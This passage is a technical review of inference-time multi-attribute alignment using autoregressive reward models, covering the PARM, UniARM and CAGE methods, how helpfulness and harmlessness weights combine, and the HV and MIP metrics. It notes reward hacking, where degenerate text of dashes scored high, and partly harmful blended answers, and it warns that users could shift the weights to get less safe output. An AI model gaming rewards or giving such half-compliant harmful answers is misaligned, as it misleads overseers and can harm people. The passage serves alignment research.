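The base model's exponent is always 1, so its influence shrinks as the ARMs' exponents grow. In the limit, the decoding loop picks the token with the highest weighted sum of ARM log-probabilities, almost regardless of the base model. The output then no longer benefits from anything that only the base model has learned.

The clearest measurements of the effects of excessive guidance come from diffusion language models, which refine a whole text in steps instead of writing it token by token. In *TESS 2* (2025), reward guidance at a weight of 0.25 improved the AlpacaEval result by 3 points. Much larger weights produced text that consisted mostly of dashes and still earned a high reward. In *Commitment Before Realization* (2026), perplexity on seven tasks was lowest at a guidance weight of 0.5, started to rise at around 1, and was 3.6 to 11.2 times its minimum at 4.

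These weights can't be converted into ARM exponents. An ARM is also a language model, so excessive guidance from one probably leads to flat, repetitive text more often than to strings of dashes. With ARMs, too, the reward can't be the only check, because a broken text may score well. Perplexity alone can also mislead. Weak guidance cut it by more than half on some of the tasks, but a text that repeats the same sentence also has low perplexity, so the calibration procedure records repetition and length as well.

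Adding attributes makes this failure more likely. If a developer tests three ARMs separately, each at an exponent of 1, and then uses all three together, the exponents add up to 3. The separate tests did not measure text quality at that strength.

### Blends that satisfy neither attribute

Weighting the reward models equally can produce a response between complying with a risky question and refusing it, which is often the best response. In an example from Xu and colleagues, the response to a question about posting as the president suggests a parody account.

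The insurance-fraud prompt from Lin and colleagues gives a worse result. With all the weight on harmlessness, the answer is a refusal, and with all of it on helpfulness, the answer lists methods of fraud. At equal weights, it offers steps to "reduce the risk of getting caught", but the steps are honest ones such as accurate claims, valid documentation and legal advice. The answer therefore neither helps with the fraud nor refuses. A second prompt asks for a way to embarrass someone in public. At weights of 0.6 for helpfulness and 0.4 for harmlessness, the answer still lists ways to humiliate a person. At 0.3 and 0.7, it advises against the idea and then gives suggestions anyway, including sharing a private moment. A single jointly trained ARM guided all these answers, so joint training doesn't prevent such incoherent mixtures. Separate ARMs have at least as much room for them, because nothing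 in their training rewards a coherent compromise.

Choosing one token at a time may make a response change direction halfway, even though each choice is reasonable by itself. The helpfulness reward may outweigh the harmlessness reward at the opening, where "There are several steps" is natural, but not later, where the dangerous details would come.

A weighted sum can also favor extremes even with perfect sampling. Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *General Alignment Has Hit a Ceiling; Edge Alignment Must Be Taken Seriously* that linear weights can't reach the concave parts of a Pareto front. As an example with single responses, suppose compliance scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness, refusal scores 0 and 1, and a cautious partial answer scores 0.45 on both. For any weights that sum to 1, either compliance or refusal has a weighted sum of at least 0.5, so the partial answer,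 at 0.45, never ranks first.

The argument fails for averages over many responses. A model that complies half the time and refuses half the time averages 0.5 on both attributes, which is higher than the partial answer scores. But a person who asks one question gets a single response, and half of the model's responses are harmful.

This failure therefore doesn't show up in average scores. A better measure is the share of responses that pass a threshold on both attributes. Scoring the first and second halves of each response separately also helps, since a sharp change in harmlessness suggests that different ARMs controlled different parts. If good compromises are rare, the developer can generate several responses and keep the one whose lower score is highest. Liang and colleagues build a similar idea into the combination itself by training one extra model to imitate responses that fail on any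 reward, then dividing by its probabilities. Their method trains the text-generating model with reinforcement learning, so it is unknown whether the idea works with ARMs and a frozen base model.

### Harmlessness as a weight or as a constraint

*Pluralistic AI Alignment Requires Inference-Time Multi-Objective Control*, a 2026 position paper, argues that systems must distinguish objectives that people may trade off from constraints that should not be negotiable, because a high score on one attribute in a weighted sum can mask a severe violation on another. Bao and colleagues want safety to take strict priority in high-risk settings, so that helpfulness cannot make up for a dangerous answer.

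The product rule can't provide that kind of priority. In the three-token example, a harmlessness exponent of 5 still leaves "Sure" with a probability of about one in 1,400. A larger exponent would lower this probability but never to zero, and it would make answers to ordinary questions worse.

A milder version of the constraint limits the average harm. Chittepu and colleagues maximize the usual KL-regularized reward subject to an average cost of at most $\tau$, where the cost $c(x,y)$ measures how harmful a response is. They show that the solution is the ordinary optimum for the reward

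$$r(x,y) - \lambda\, c(x,y)$$

with a single multiplier $\lambda \geq 0$. A constraint on average harm is therefore equivalent to some weight on harmlessness. What changes is how the developer finds the weight: from a stated limit instead of by feel. Bao and colleagues cite this type of constrained training as a way to give safety priority, but it is really another weighted sum.

To find $\lambda$, Chittepu and colleagues sample responses from the base model for a small set of prompts and score them. The average cost under the optimum never increases as $\lambda$ rises, so a binary search can find the value that just meets the limit. For a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, this value was 0.6. When they used the combined score to pick the best of several complete responses, smaller values led to costs above the limit, and larger ones reduced helpfulness unnecessarily.

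For methods that steer token by token, the guarantee doesn't hold, and $\lambda$ is only a reasonable starting point. ARGS, PARGS and CD-Q were tested and were less helpful than the unsteered model; ARMs were not tested. A developer can still use the same search by fixing the helpfulness exponent and generating text at the midpoint of a range of harmlessness exponents. If the measured cost is above the limit, the developer keeps the upper half of the range, and otherwise the lower half. Five rounds narrow a range of 0 to 5 to a width of about 0.16. Since the product rule is inexact, the cost might not fall steadily as the harmlessness exponent rises, so it is worth measuring the cost at a few other exponents too.

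One weakness of limiting the average cost is that a single response in a hundred with a cost of 100 counts the same as a hundred responses with a cost of 1 each. The limit also holds only for prompts like those in the calibration set. Chittepu and colleagues suggest repeating the calibration on resampled prompts and using one of the higher values of $\lambda$, though they haven't analyzed how well this works.

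There is still a good case for using plain weights instead of hard constraints. Most harm in everyday use is a matter of degree, but a hard constraint needs a fixed cutoff. Bao and colleagues describe a security expert who asks for code to analyze vulnerabilities, and a hard constraint could block this request as easily as a badly chosen weight could. Weights also make the trade-off visible and adjustable, which Tsoi and Dönmez list as an advantage. Finally, a constraint needs a harm score with a meaningful zero. An ARM trained on preference pairs doesn't have one, so the developer would need a separate model trained on absolute judgments of harm.

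A system can combine the two approaches. Weights suit choices on which reasonable users differ, such as how cautious a medical answer should sound. A separate classifier can check the finished response and block the few outcomes that are never acceptable, whatever the weights. The harmlessness exponent can also have a minimum that users can't lower. Otherwise, as Tsoi and Dönmez warn, anyone can shift the weights toward helpfulness to get less safe answers. The developer should set that minimum by testing adversarial prompts at the most permissive setting users can reach, where the harmlessness ARM gives the least protection.

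## Training the attributes together, or changing how rewards combine

Calibrating the exponents adjusts the ARMs after training. Lin and colleagues, who presented an alternative called PARM at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, argue that training each ARM separately causes two problems. First, the system needs more computation, because with $k$ attributes it has to run $k$ ARMs at every token in addition to the base model. Second, the developer trains each ARM without accounting for the others, so their rewards may conflict when the system adds them up, and the text may not match the user's weights.

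PARM and the later UniARM each train one ARM for all attributes. CAGE, from May 2026, keeps the separate ARMs but replaces the weighted sum of their rewards.

### What the extra models cost

| Test | Attributes | Separate ARMs | One joint ARM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues: 7B base model, 1.1B ARMs, 512 tokens | 3 | 48.4 s | 39.0 s |
| Xie and colleagues: 13B base model, 7B ARMs, 128 tokens | 3 | 18.6 s | 8.7 s |
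| *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment*: 7B base model and ARMs, up to 512 tokens | 2 | 22.3 s | 14.3 s |

Lin and colleagues write that a single ARM makes inference $k$ times as fast, but with three attributes they measured a speedup of only 1.24 times. The speedup is small because the base model accounts for most of the computation in that test and has to run either way. The saving is much larger when the ARMs are about as big as the base model.

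If time were proportional to model size, the factor would be about 1.3 in the first test, 1.7 in the second and 1.5 in the third. Only the second measurement, 2.1, is far from these estimates. It would mean that each 7-billion-parameter ARM needs 5.0 seconds and the 13-billion-parameter base model only 3.7. Something other than size must have slowed the separate ARMs, perhaps the way the software applied their adapters.

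Batching can reduce the running time of separate ARMs that share a starting model. *MATO* (Luo, Vu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar approach without ARMs, steering a model with copies of itself, each prompted for a different preference. Running the copies as a batch reduced the time to 0.12–0.15 seconds per token, compared with 0.05 for methods that run one model once. Part of the remaining difference comes from the method's other calculations at each token.

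With three attributes, a joint ARM also has a third as many trainable parameters as separate ARMs. PARM has 1.53 million instead of 4.59 million, and UniARM has 6.29 million instead of 18.87 million. This matters little in practice because the adapters are small either way.

### Where separately trained rewards conflict

For whole responses, accurate ARMs don't need to take each other into account. The user asks for a weighted sum of rewards, and adding the ARMs' rewards gives exactly that. The conflict arises at single tokens. Suppose four two-token responses have these rewards, and the base model finds all four equally likely:

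| Response | Helpfulness, $\exp r$ | Harmlessness, $\exp r$ | Equal weights, $\exp r$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A c | 9 | 1 | 3 |
| A d | 1 | 9 | 3 |
| B c | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| B d | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The opening A leads to a response that is good on one attribute and bad on the other, while B leads to a decent compromise. Each separate ARM gives A a first-token probability of 10/18, because one response that starts with A is excellent on that ARM's attribute. With exponents of 0.5, the product rule picks A 56% of the time. An ARM for the equally weighted reward would give A a probability of 6/14, or 43%, the optimal value here.

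This gives the objection a concrete basis, though Lin and colleagues describe the conflict only as a possibility and don't measure it separately from the overall results.

### PARM: one reward model that takes the weights as input

PARM is a single ARM whose parameters depend on the preference vector. Ordinary LoRA changes a weight matrix $\theta_0$ by adding a product $BA$, where $A$ reduces the layer's input to $r$ numbers and $B$ expands them to the size of the output. PARM puts a small $r \times r$ matrix between the two:

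$$\theta(\alpha) = \theta_0 + s\,B\,W(\alpha)\,A$$

Here $s$ is a fixed scaling factor. In a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs and $r = 8$, $A$ turns 4,096 numbers into 8, $W(\alpha)$ mixes those 8 according to the user's weights, and $B$ turns the result into 4,096 adjustments to the output.

Lin and colleagues split this update into two blocks:

$$B\,W(\alpha)\,A = B_1 W_1 A_1 + B_2 W_2(\alpha) A_2$$

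The first block is the same for every user and can learn what the attributes have in common, such as a preference for coherent answers. The second depends on the preference vector. A linear layer computes $W_2$ from the weights, which amounts to training one small matrix $M_i$ per attribute and averaging them:

$$W_2(\alpha) = \sum_i \alpha_i M_i$$

For weights of 0.7 and 0.3, $W_2$ is $0.7M_1 + 0.3M_2$. Both blocks have rank 4 by default, so a third attribute adds only 16 parameters per adapted weight matrix.

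**The dimension argument.** Lin and colleagues prove that the form $BWA$ is more expressive than $BA$. Let $b_i$ be the columns of $B$ and $a_j$ the rows of $A$, written as column vectors. Then

$$BA = \sum_{i} b_i a_i^\top, \qquad BWA = \sum_{i}\sum_{j} w_{ij}\, b_i a_j^\top$$

The first sum has $r$ terms and the second has $r^2$. The proof shows that the $r^2$ matrices $b_i a_j^\top$ are linearly independent if $A$ and $B$ have full rank. Suppose a linear combination of them with coefficients $c_{ij}$ equals zero. Grouping the terms gives $\sum_i b_i \big(\sum_j c_{ij} a_j^\top\big) = 0$. Since the $b_i$ are independent, every inner sum must be zero, and since the $a_j$ are independent, every $c_{ij}$ must be zero. When $r = 4$ and $A$ and $B$ are fixed, changing $W$ therefore varies the update over 16 dimensions instead of 4.

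This helps because PARM uses the same $A$ and $B$ for all users. With two attributes, $W_2(\alpha)$ moves along a straight line from $M_2$ to $M_1$ as the weight shifts toward the first attribute, and the full matrix gives training more freedom to choose the two endpoints. At any single preference vector, PARM is no more expressive than ordinary LoRA of the same rank, which also trains $B$ and can represent $BWA$ as $B'A$ with $B' = BW$.

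**The training loop.** Each update has five steps:

1. Draw a random preference vector, for example (0.7, 0.3).
2. Compute the ARM's parameters for this vector.
3. For each attribute, take a batch of pairs with that attribute's labels and compute the usual ARM loss with these parameters.
4. Multiply each loss by its attribute's weight and add the results. Losses of 0.60 and 0.80 give 0.7 × 0.60 + 0.3 × 0.80 = 0.66.
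5. Update $A$, $B$, $W_1$ and the linear layer by gradient descent.

The CAGE paper's version of PARM draws the random vectors from a Dirichlet distribution with a concentration of 0.5, which favors extreme weights. With two attributes, one weight exceeds 0.9 in 41% of draws, compared with 20% if all vectors were equally likely.

The system computes the adapter once for the user's preference vector, then generates text by applying the product rule with this one ARM and an exponent of $1/\beta$. The exponent now sets only the total strength. A developer can't strengthen harmlessness alone beyond a weight of 1, whereas Xu and colleagues used an exponent of 5.

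### Averaging labels instead of rewards

PARM's loss doesn't target quite the same thing as a weighted sum of rewards. Suppose that on attribute $i$, people prefer the first response of a pair with probability $p_i$. For that pair, the weighted loss is lowest when the ARM predicts the weighted average of these probabilities:

$$\sigma(\beta_r \Delta) = \sum_i \alpha_i\, p_i$$

Separate ARMs with the same training scale and exponents of $\alpha_i$ average the log-odds instead. The difference is small in the four-response example, where a perfectly trained PARM would give A a probability of 45% and the optimum is 43%. The difference is large when labelers are nearly unanimous on one attribute. If 90% prefer the first response for helpfulness but only 1% prefer it for harmlessness, equal weights give it a combined preference of 45.5% under PARM's loss and 23% with separate ARMs.

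In PARM's loss, an attribute's influence on a pair can't exceed its weight, however one-sided its labels are. This removes one reason why equal weights can have unequal effects, but it also discards information about how serious a conflict is. If all labelers agree on each attribute and the weights are 0.6 for helpfulness and 0.4 for harmlessness, the ideal prediction is 60% in favor of the more helpful response whenever the two attributes conflict, whether the other response is slightly more polite or avoids explaining how to make a weapon.

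PARM's loss, like the loss for separate ARMs, doesn't include the base model, so joint training doesn't correct for continuations that a particular base model rarely generates.

### UniARM: scaling and shifting shared features

Xie and colleagues argue that PARM's two blocks can become entangled, because both process the text and the loss doesn't force general features into one block and attribute-specific features into the other. Raising the weight on harmlessness could then also change features that helpfulness depends on.

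Their example is the question about vandalizing a classroom. PARM's answer scores 8.3 for helpfulness when all the weight is on helpfulness, but 11.1 at equal weights. When the helpfulness weight drops from 0.5 to 0.4, the harmlessness score jumps from −36.3 to −5.6. UniARM's largest jump on this prompt is 22 points, compared with 31 for PARM. The pattern is consistent with entanglement but doesn't prove it, because the score will also jump whenever a small change in weights makes a base model refuse instead of comply.

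UniARM restricts what the preferences can change. It starts from a short description of each attribute, such as "The response should be cheerful and amusing." The ARM's embedding layer turns each description into a vector $o_i$, and the user's weights combine these into one preference embedding:

$$o' = \sum_i \alpha_i\, o_i$$

In each adapted layer, an ordinary low-rank update computes shared features $h'$ from the text, with no influence from the preferences:

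$$h' = (W_{\text{base}} + B_1 W_1 A_1)\,h$$

Here $W_{\text{base}}$ is the weight matrix of the ARM's starting model, and $h$ is the layer's input. A second set of small matrices turns the preference embedding into a scale $\gamma$ and a shift $\eta$ for every feature:

$$\gamma = B_2 W_\gamma A_2\, o', \qquad \eta = B_2 W_\eta A_2\, o', \qquad \tilde h = (1 + \gamma) \odot h' + \eta$$

Here $\odot$ means element-by-element multiplication. For a feature with a value of 2.0, $\gamma = 0.1$ and $\eta = -0.3$ give 1.1 × 2.0 − 0.3 = 1.9. Within each layer, the preferences can amplify, weaken or shift a feature, but they can't combine several features into a new one as PARM's $W_2(\alpha)$ can.

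For a fixed preference vector, the system can merge the scale and shift into the layer's weights and bias, so they add no work per token. A server whose users choose different preference vectors would need a merged copy for each one, or would have to leave the scale and shift unmerged. With separate ARMs, requests with different preference vectors can share the same model passes, and only the exponents differ.

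Xie and colleagues test only the three attributes they trained on, so there is no evidence that a developer can add an attribute just by writing a new description.

**A loss on the overall preference.** UniARM also adds a second loss to PARM's weighted sum:

$$\sum_i \alpha_i\, \ell_i + \lambda\, \ell_{\text{overall}}$$

Reward models score both responses on every attribute, and the overall label goes to the response with the higher weighted score. Xie and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.5 for helpfulness and harmlessness and to 0.2 for the three-attribute task.

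The overall label restores information about the size of a conflict, but it also brings back the problem of scale. In the classroom example, the list of ways to vandalize beats the plain refusal by 14 points on helpfulness but loses by 50 on harmlessness, so the refusal wins the overall comparison until the helpfulness weight exceeds 0.78. At a weight of 0.6, PARM's loss would favor the list with a probability of 60%. Adding the overall loss at $\lambda = 0.5$ lowers this to 0.6/1.5, or 40%. A developer may want that, but the result depends on the units of two unrelated reward models. The overall loss also needs numerical scores, so a dataset with only one human label per attribute isn't enough.

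### What the ablations isolate

Both papers tested variants on PKU-SafeRLHF-10K with a 7-billion-parameter Alpaca base model. Hypervolume (HV) measures how good and varied the available trade-offs are, and mean inner product (MIP) measures how well each result scores under the weights that produced it. Higher values are better for both.

| Paper | Variant | HV | MIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | SVD-LoRA, where each weight scales a single direction | 101.81 | 1.62 |
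| | PARM without the shared block | 104.42 | 2.38 |
| | PARM | 113.38 | 2.59 |
| Xie and colleagues | PARM | 108.95 | 2.75 |
| | UniARM with only the scale and shift | 99.52 | 2.20 |
| | UniARM without the overall loss | 123.53 | 3.23 |
| | UniARM | 129.16 | 3.58 |

The shared block appears to matter more than the number of dimensions in the preference-dependent block. Adding the shared block to PARM improves both measures, even though the preference-dependent block's rank falls from 8 to 4 and its dimensions therefore fall from 64 to 16. The shared block is even more important in UniARM, probably because the scale and shift can't learn anything from the text by themselves. The scale-and-shift design accounts for about 70% of UniARM's gain over PARM in HV and almost 60% in MIP, and the overall loss accounts for the rest.

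Small differences in the table could be noise. Neither paper reports the spread over repeated training runs, and PARM's HV differs by 4.4 between the two papers, though they also used different maximum response lengths. The gain of 2.6 from SVD-LoRA to PARM without the shared block is smaller than that 4.4 difference.

These ablations don't measure the benefit of joint training, because every variant uses it. Both joint methods outperform separate ARMs in these two papers, but in most of the comparisons the joint ARMs also trained for longer, two or three epochs instead of one. The exception is Lin and colleagues' three-attribute test, in which PARM and the separate ARMs all trained for one epoch.

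### CAGE: computing an equilibrium at each token

CAGE needs no further training. Its name comes from common agency, an economic model in which several principals pay one agent. The attributes take the role of principals and the base model that of the agent. At each step, the method considers the base model's 50 most likely tokens and gives each token $v$ a reward for each attribute $j$:

$$q_j(v) = \log \pi_j(v) - \log \pi_{\text{base}}(v)$$

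A solver then chooses how much of this reward to apply. The applied part, called the incentive $y_j(v)$, must lie between 0 and $w_j q_j(v)$, where $w_j$ is the user's weight. The incentives change the base model's distribution to

$$\pi(v) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(v)\, \exp\Big(\frac{1}{\tau}\sum_j y_j(v)\Big)$$

The constant $\tau$ is 0.1 by default, and smaller values mean stronger steering. Each attribute has a utility, which is the average reward it gains minus the incentive it pays:

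$$u_j = \sum_v \pi(v)\,\big(w_j q_j(v) - y_j(v)\big)$$

A set of incentives is an equilibrium if changing one attribute's incentives alone cannot increase that attribute's utility. The solver finds an equilibrium by maximizing each attribute's utility in turn while holding the other attributes' incentives fixed, and repeating until the values settle.

The bounds assume non-negative rewards, but $q_j(v)$ is negative whenever the ARM gives a token a lower probability than the base model does. An implementation has to shift or clip these values, but the paper doesn't describe this step. Clipping would prevent the harmlessness ARM from penalizing a dangerous token directly.

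**A case with two tokens.** Suppose the base model gives "Sure" and "Sorry" a probability of 0.5 each. The weighted helpfulness reward is 1 for "Sure" and 0 for "Sorry", and the weighted harmlessness reward is 0 for "Sure" and 1.5 for "Sorry". Let $a$ be the incentive for "Sure", $b$ the incentive for "Sorry", and $p$ the resulting probability of "Sure". The two utilities are $p(1-a)$ and $(1-p)(1.5-b)$. Setting their derivatives to zero gives

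$$(1-p)(1-a) = \tau, \qquad p\,(1.5-b) = \tau, \qquad p = \sigma\Big(\frac{a-b}{\tau}\Big)$$

With $\tau = 0.1$ and both incentives starting at zero, the solver proceeds like this:

| Round | $a$ | $b$ | Probability of "Sure" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.195 | 0.245 | 38% |
| 2 | 0.405 | 0.423 | 45% |
| 3 | 0.549 | 0.611 | 35% |
| Equilibrium | 0.874 | 1.010 | 20% |

If both incentives were at their upper limits, the probability of "Sure" would be only 0.7%. The harmlessness incentive stops well below its limit of 1.5 because "Sorry" is already likely, and the drawbacks of a higher incentive would outweigh the benefits. CAGE therefore reduces the effect of a dominant attribute, which may improve balance but gives weaker protection when that attribute is harmlessness.

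Agreement between attributes also has little effect. If only one attribute favors "Sure", with a weighted reward of 1, the equilibrium probability is 88%. If a second attribute favors it equally, the probability rises only to 89%, because the incentive from each attribute shrinks when the other already raises the probability.

**Gaps in the theory.** The paper states that the equilibrium maximizes the following quantity, where $J$ is the number of attributes:

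$$\sum_v \pi(v) \sum_j w_j q_j(v) - J\tau\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}) - J \max_v\Big(-\tau \log \frac{\pi(v)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v)}\Big)$$

In the two-token case, this formula gives "Sure" a probability of 44%, but the game as defined has its equilibrium at 20%. The proof treats a term that depends on $\pi$ as constant and drops it. The proof that the equilibrium is unique uses a similar formula, which gives 25% here, so developers can't rely on the equilibrium being unique in general.

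The stability theorem doesn't cover the settings in the experiments either. With two attributes and 50 candidate tokens, it requires $\tau$ to be at least about two million times the bound on the part of the rewards that the incentives leave unused. According to the paper, the solver may also fail to converge, so a system needs a fallback, such as the ordinary product rule.

CAGE also steers much more strongly than the separate ARMs in the same paper, and the comparison doesn't control for this difference. The separate ARMs' exponents sum to 1, whereas CAGE's $\tau = 0.1$ multiplies the incentives by 10. If the weights sum to 1 and every incentive reaches its limit, the ARMs' exponents in CAGE sum to 10 and the base model's exponent is −9. The base model then contributes little beyond its list of 50 candidates.

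The safety experiments always pick the most likely token. With two candidates and both incentives between their limits, the equilibrium never changes which token is most likely. With more candidates it can, but the paper's large reported gains may come mostly from stronger steering. Testing the product rule with the same log-ratios, candidates and strength would show how much the game itself adds.

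**Inference time.** CAGE took 67.0 seconds per prompt on an A100 GPU, compared with 22.3 for separate ARMs combined by the product rule and 14.3 for PARM. Responses were at most 512 tokens long, so CAGE took at least 0.13 seconds per token. It runs the same three models as the product rule, so the solver probably accounts for about two thirds of CAGE's time. HV was almost the same with 20 candidate tokens as with 100, so shortening the candidate list is an easy way to try to reduce the time.

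A variant called CAGE+ gets its rewards from a single PARM, which it queries once per attribute with all the weight on that attribute. Whether to train the attributes jointly is therefore a separate choice from whether to use the equilibrium.

### Adjusting the weights with a formula

Luo and colleagues change the balance during generation without an iterative solver. They add up each attribute's reward over the text so far, $R_i$, and lower the weight of attributes that are already doing well:

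$$w_i^* \propto w_i\, \exp(-R_i/\tau)$$

With equal initial weights, $\tau = 1$ and accumulated rewards of 2 and 1, the weights become 0.27 and 0.73. These rewards are log-ratios between a prompted and an unprompted model. An ARM would need a similar ratio, since its raw log-probabilities fall with every token. The correction can become extreme as the text gets longer. If the accumulated rewards differ by 5, the attribute with the higher reward keeps less than 1% of the weight.

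In a test with the small model Qwen3-0.6B, removing this adjustment lowered the average preference score from 2.99 to 2.88 on a five-point scale. The effect is small, but the formula takes almost no computation, so it is worth trying before CAGE.

### What separate training keeps

The design of Xu and colleagues lets a developer add an attribute without changing the existing ARMs. Adding one to PARM or UniARM requires retraining the joint model, which may change its behavior on the old attributes. The training doesn't take long, since the CAGE paper reports 1.6 hours for PARM on the safety task and the same for each separate ARM. Retesting every attribute and many combinations of weights is more work.

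Replacing an ARM is just as simple. If users find a way around the harmlessness ARM, the developer can train a better one without retraining the helpfulness ARM, but must recalibrate the exponents. Each ARM can also have its own training scale, starting model and size, so the developer can use a larger model for a subtle attribute than for a simple one.

Separate ARMs are also easier to audit. Each has one set of parameters, and a developer can test it against its own labels. The developer can also log how much each attribute contributed to the choice of each token. A joint ARM returns one combined reward, and its parameters change with the preference vector, so testing it with all the weight on harmlessness reveals little about how it scores harmlessness at a weight of 0.3.

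Finally, separate training lets the data stay with its owner. A hospital could train an ARM on confidential ratings of medical answers and share only the adapter. PARM's training loop needs a batch for every attribute at each update, so the owners have to either pool their labels or exchange gradients. UniARM's overall loss also needs scores on all attributes for the same responses. Sharing only an adapter doesn't fully guarantee privacy, because trained parameters can reveal something about their training data.

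### When to use which

Separate ARMs suit a system whose attributes are still changing, whose labels belong to different organizations, or whose operators must be able to explain which attribute influenced an answer. They are also the simpler choice when the ARMs are much smaller than the base model, because the extra passes then add little computation, and when the attributes rarely conflict, because joint training would have few conflicts to resolve.

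A joint ARM is the better choice when the set of attributes is fixed, the attributes often conflict, and all the labels are in one place. The case for it is strongest when separate ARMs would be nearly as large as the base model or there would be many of them. Xie and colleagues' results favor UniARM over PARM. A developer without numerical scores can leave out UniARM's overall loss. In the ablation, UniARM without that loss still gave better results than PARM.

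CAGE is worth using only where a response can take three times as long, such as when generating training data overnight, and only if it beats a product rule of equal strength on the developer's own prompts.

With dozens of attributes, training an ARM for each may not be practical. Luo and colleagues used a dataset with 107 preferences, four of them assigned to each question, and left out methods that need training for each objective. With Qwen3-8B, listing the preferences in the prompt raised the average score from 3.66 to 4.19, and their full method reached 4.30. For a developer with a capable base model, a prompt is therefore a reasonable first thing to try. However, numerical weights written into the prompt affected the balance between preferences unevenly, so prompting gives limited control over it.

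It is also possible to combine joint and separate training. A developer could train one joint ARM for helpfulness and harmlessness, which every user needs and which often conflict, and add optional attributes such as humor as separate ARMs with their own exponents:

$$\tilde\pi(y_t) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y_t)\; \pi_{\theta(\alpha)}(y_t)^{1/\beta}\; \pi_{\text{humor}}(y_t)^{w}$$

Users who don't want humor set $w$ to zero, and the system then skips that model's pass.

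## Measuring how well the weights control the trade-off

The case for PARM, UniARM and CAGE over separate ARMs rests mostly on two metrics, hypervolume (HV) and mean inner product (MIP). Both come from the same experiment. For each preference vector, the system answers every test prompt and a scoring model grades the answers on each attribute. The average grades for that vector form one point, such as 2 for helpfulness and 3 for harmlessness.

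### Hypervolume and mean inner product

HV measures how much of the space of possible scores the points cover. A point dominates every combination of scores that is no better on any attribute. HV is the area (or the volume, with three attributes) that at least one point dominates, measured from a reference point $z$:

$$\text{HV}_z(S) = \text{volume of } \{\,p : z \le p \le q \text{ for some } q \in S\,\}$$

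Suppose three preference vectors give the scores (1, 3), (2, 2) and (3, 1), and the reference point is (0, 0). Each score and the reference point form opposite corners of a rectangle. Together, the three rectangles cover an area that is 3 high for the first unit of width, 2 high for the second and 1 high for the third, so HV is 3 + 2 + 1 = 6.

MIP multiplies each preference vector $\alpha^{(j)}$ by the scores $q^{(j)}$ that it produced, adds up the products, and averages over the $K$ vectors:

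$$\text{MIP} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} \alpha^{(j)} \cdot q^{(j)}$$

| Preference vector | Scores | Weighted sum | Scores in reverse order | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.25, 0.75) | (1, 3) | 2.5 | (3, 1) | 1.5 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | (2, 2) | 2.0 | (2, 2) | 2.0 |
| (0.75, 0.25) | (3, 1) | 2.5 | (1, 3) | 1.5 |
| Average (MIP) | | 2.33 | | 1.67 |

The second system does the opposite of what its users ask for. MIP detects this fault, but the system's HV is also 6 because HV depends only on which points exist.

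In Lin and colleagues, Xie and colleagues, and *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment* (the CAGE paper), the HV formula has the inequalities reversed, $q \le p \le z$. That form suits losses, where lower is better. Anyone who applies it to rewards has to negate them first, or worse answers will give a larger HV.

### What MIP leaves open

A high MIP doesn't prove that the weights do anything. A system that scores (2.5, 2.5) whatever the user asks for has an MIP of 2.5 and an HV of 6.25, so it beats the well-behaved system above on both measures. To separate the two effects, one can split MIP into a part for the general level of the scores and a part for control:

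$$\text{MIP} = \sum_i \bar\alpha_i\, \bar q_i + \sum_i \text{Cov}(\alpha_i, q_i)$$

Here $\bar\alpha_i$ and $\bar q_i$ are the average weight and average score for attribute $i$. The first sum is the MIP we would expect after randomly shuffling the results among the preference vectors. The second is positive when attributes score higher as their weights rise. In the table, the second sum is +0.33 for the first system, −0.33 for the second, and zero for the system that ignores its users.

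The split changes how to interpret a real example. Xie and colleagues list scores at 11 preference vectors for PARM's and UniARM's answers to the question about vandalizing a classroom. From these scores, one can compute the MIP for this single prompt and compare it with the MIP of a system that gives PARM's plain refusal at every setting.

| | MIP | Level | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| PARM | 1.8 | −6.5 | 8.3 |
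| UniARM | 4.9 | −3.5 | 8.4 |
| Same refusal at every setting | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0 |

The refusal has the highest MIP even though it ignores the weights. UniARM's lead over PARM comes almost entirely from the general level of its scores. Xie and colleagues chose this single prompt as an illustration, so the split could look different over the whole test set. The control part also measures only the overall trend, and UniARM responds more smoothly here. As the weight on harmlessness rises in ten steps, the harmlessness score drops at one step for UniARM and at four for PARM, ignoring a difference of 0.01 between identical answers.

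### How the units affect the ranking

Adding a constant to all scores on one attribute raises every method's MIP by the same amount, so the ranking stays the same but the percentage differences change. Lin and colleagues report that PARM's MIP of 2.59 is 223.8% higher than the 0.80 of separate ARMs. If every score were 5 points higher, the MIPs would be 7.59 and 5.80, a difference of 31%. Because the zero point of a reward model is arbitrary, only the absolute difference of 1.79 is meaningful.

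Rescaling one attribute's scores can change the MIP ranking. At equal weights, scores of (3, 1) beat (1, 2), but if the second attribute's scores triple, the pairs become (3, 3) and (1, 6), and the second wins. On the classroom prompt, the helpfulness scores span about 20 points and the harmlessness scores about 62. MIP on raw scores therefore depends mostly on harmlessness, even though the preference vectors are symmetric in the two attributes.

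HV has the opposite weakness. Rescaling an axis multiplies every method's HV by the same factor, if the reference point is rescaled too, but shifting the reference point can reverse the ranking. With the reference point at (0, 0), the fixed system at (2.5, 2.5) has a higher HV than the three-point system (6.25 versus 6), but with the reference point at (−1, −1), it has a lower one (12.25 versus 13). None of the three papers gives the coordinates of its reference point.

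### Win rates against the base model

Xu and colleagues used neither measure in their multi-attribute test. They steered Alpaca-7B with a helpfulness ARM and a harmlessness ARM, both trained on PKU-SafeRLHF-10K, and generated answers to 500 prompts. GPT-4 compared each answer with the unsteered model's, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Each setting of the exponents gave one point, with the two win rates as its coordinates and ties counted as half a win.

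The resulting front was compared with those of two methods that train the text-generating model itself. Rewarded Soups fine-tunes one copy of the model per attribute and averages the copies' parameters according to the user's weights. Multi-objective reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model on the weighted sum of several rewards and needs a new training run for every set of weights. The separate ARMs reached a better front than Rewarded Soups and did about as well as multi-objective RL.

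Matching multi-objective RL without retraining is a good result. However, Xu and colleagues present the fronts only as a plot. With 500 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so small gaps between the curves mean little. The range of settings also favored the ARMs somewhat. Their harmlessness exponent went up to 5, whereas the two weights in Rewarded Soups always summed to 1, so it could only mix the two trained models.

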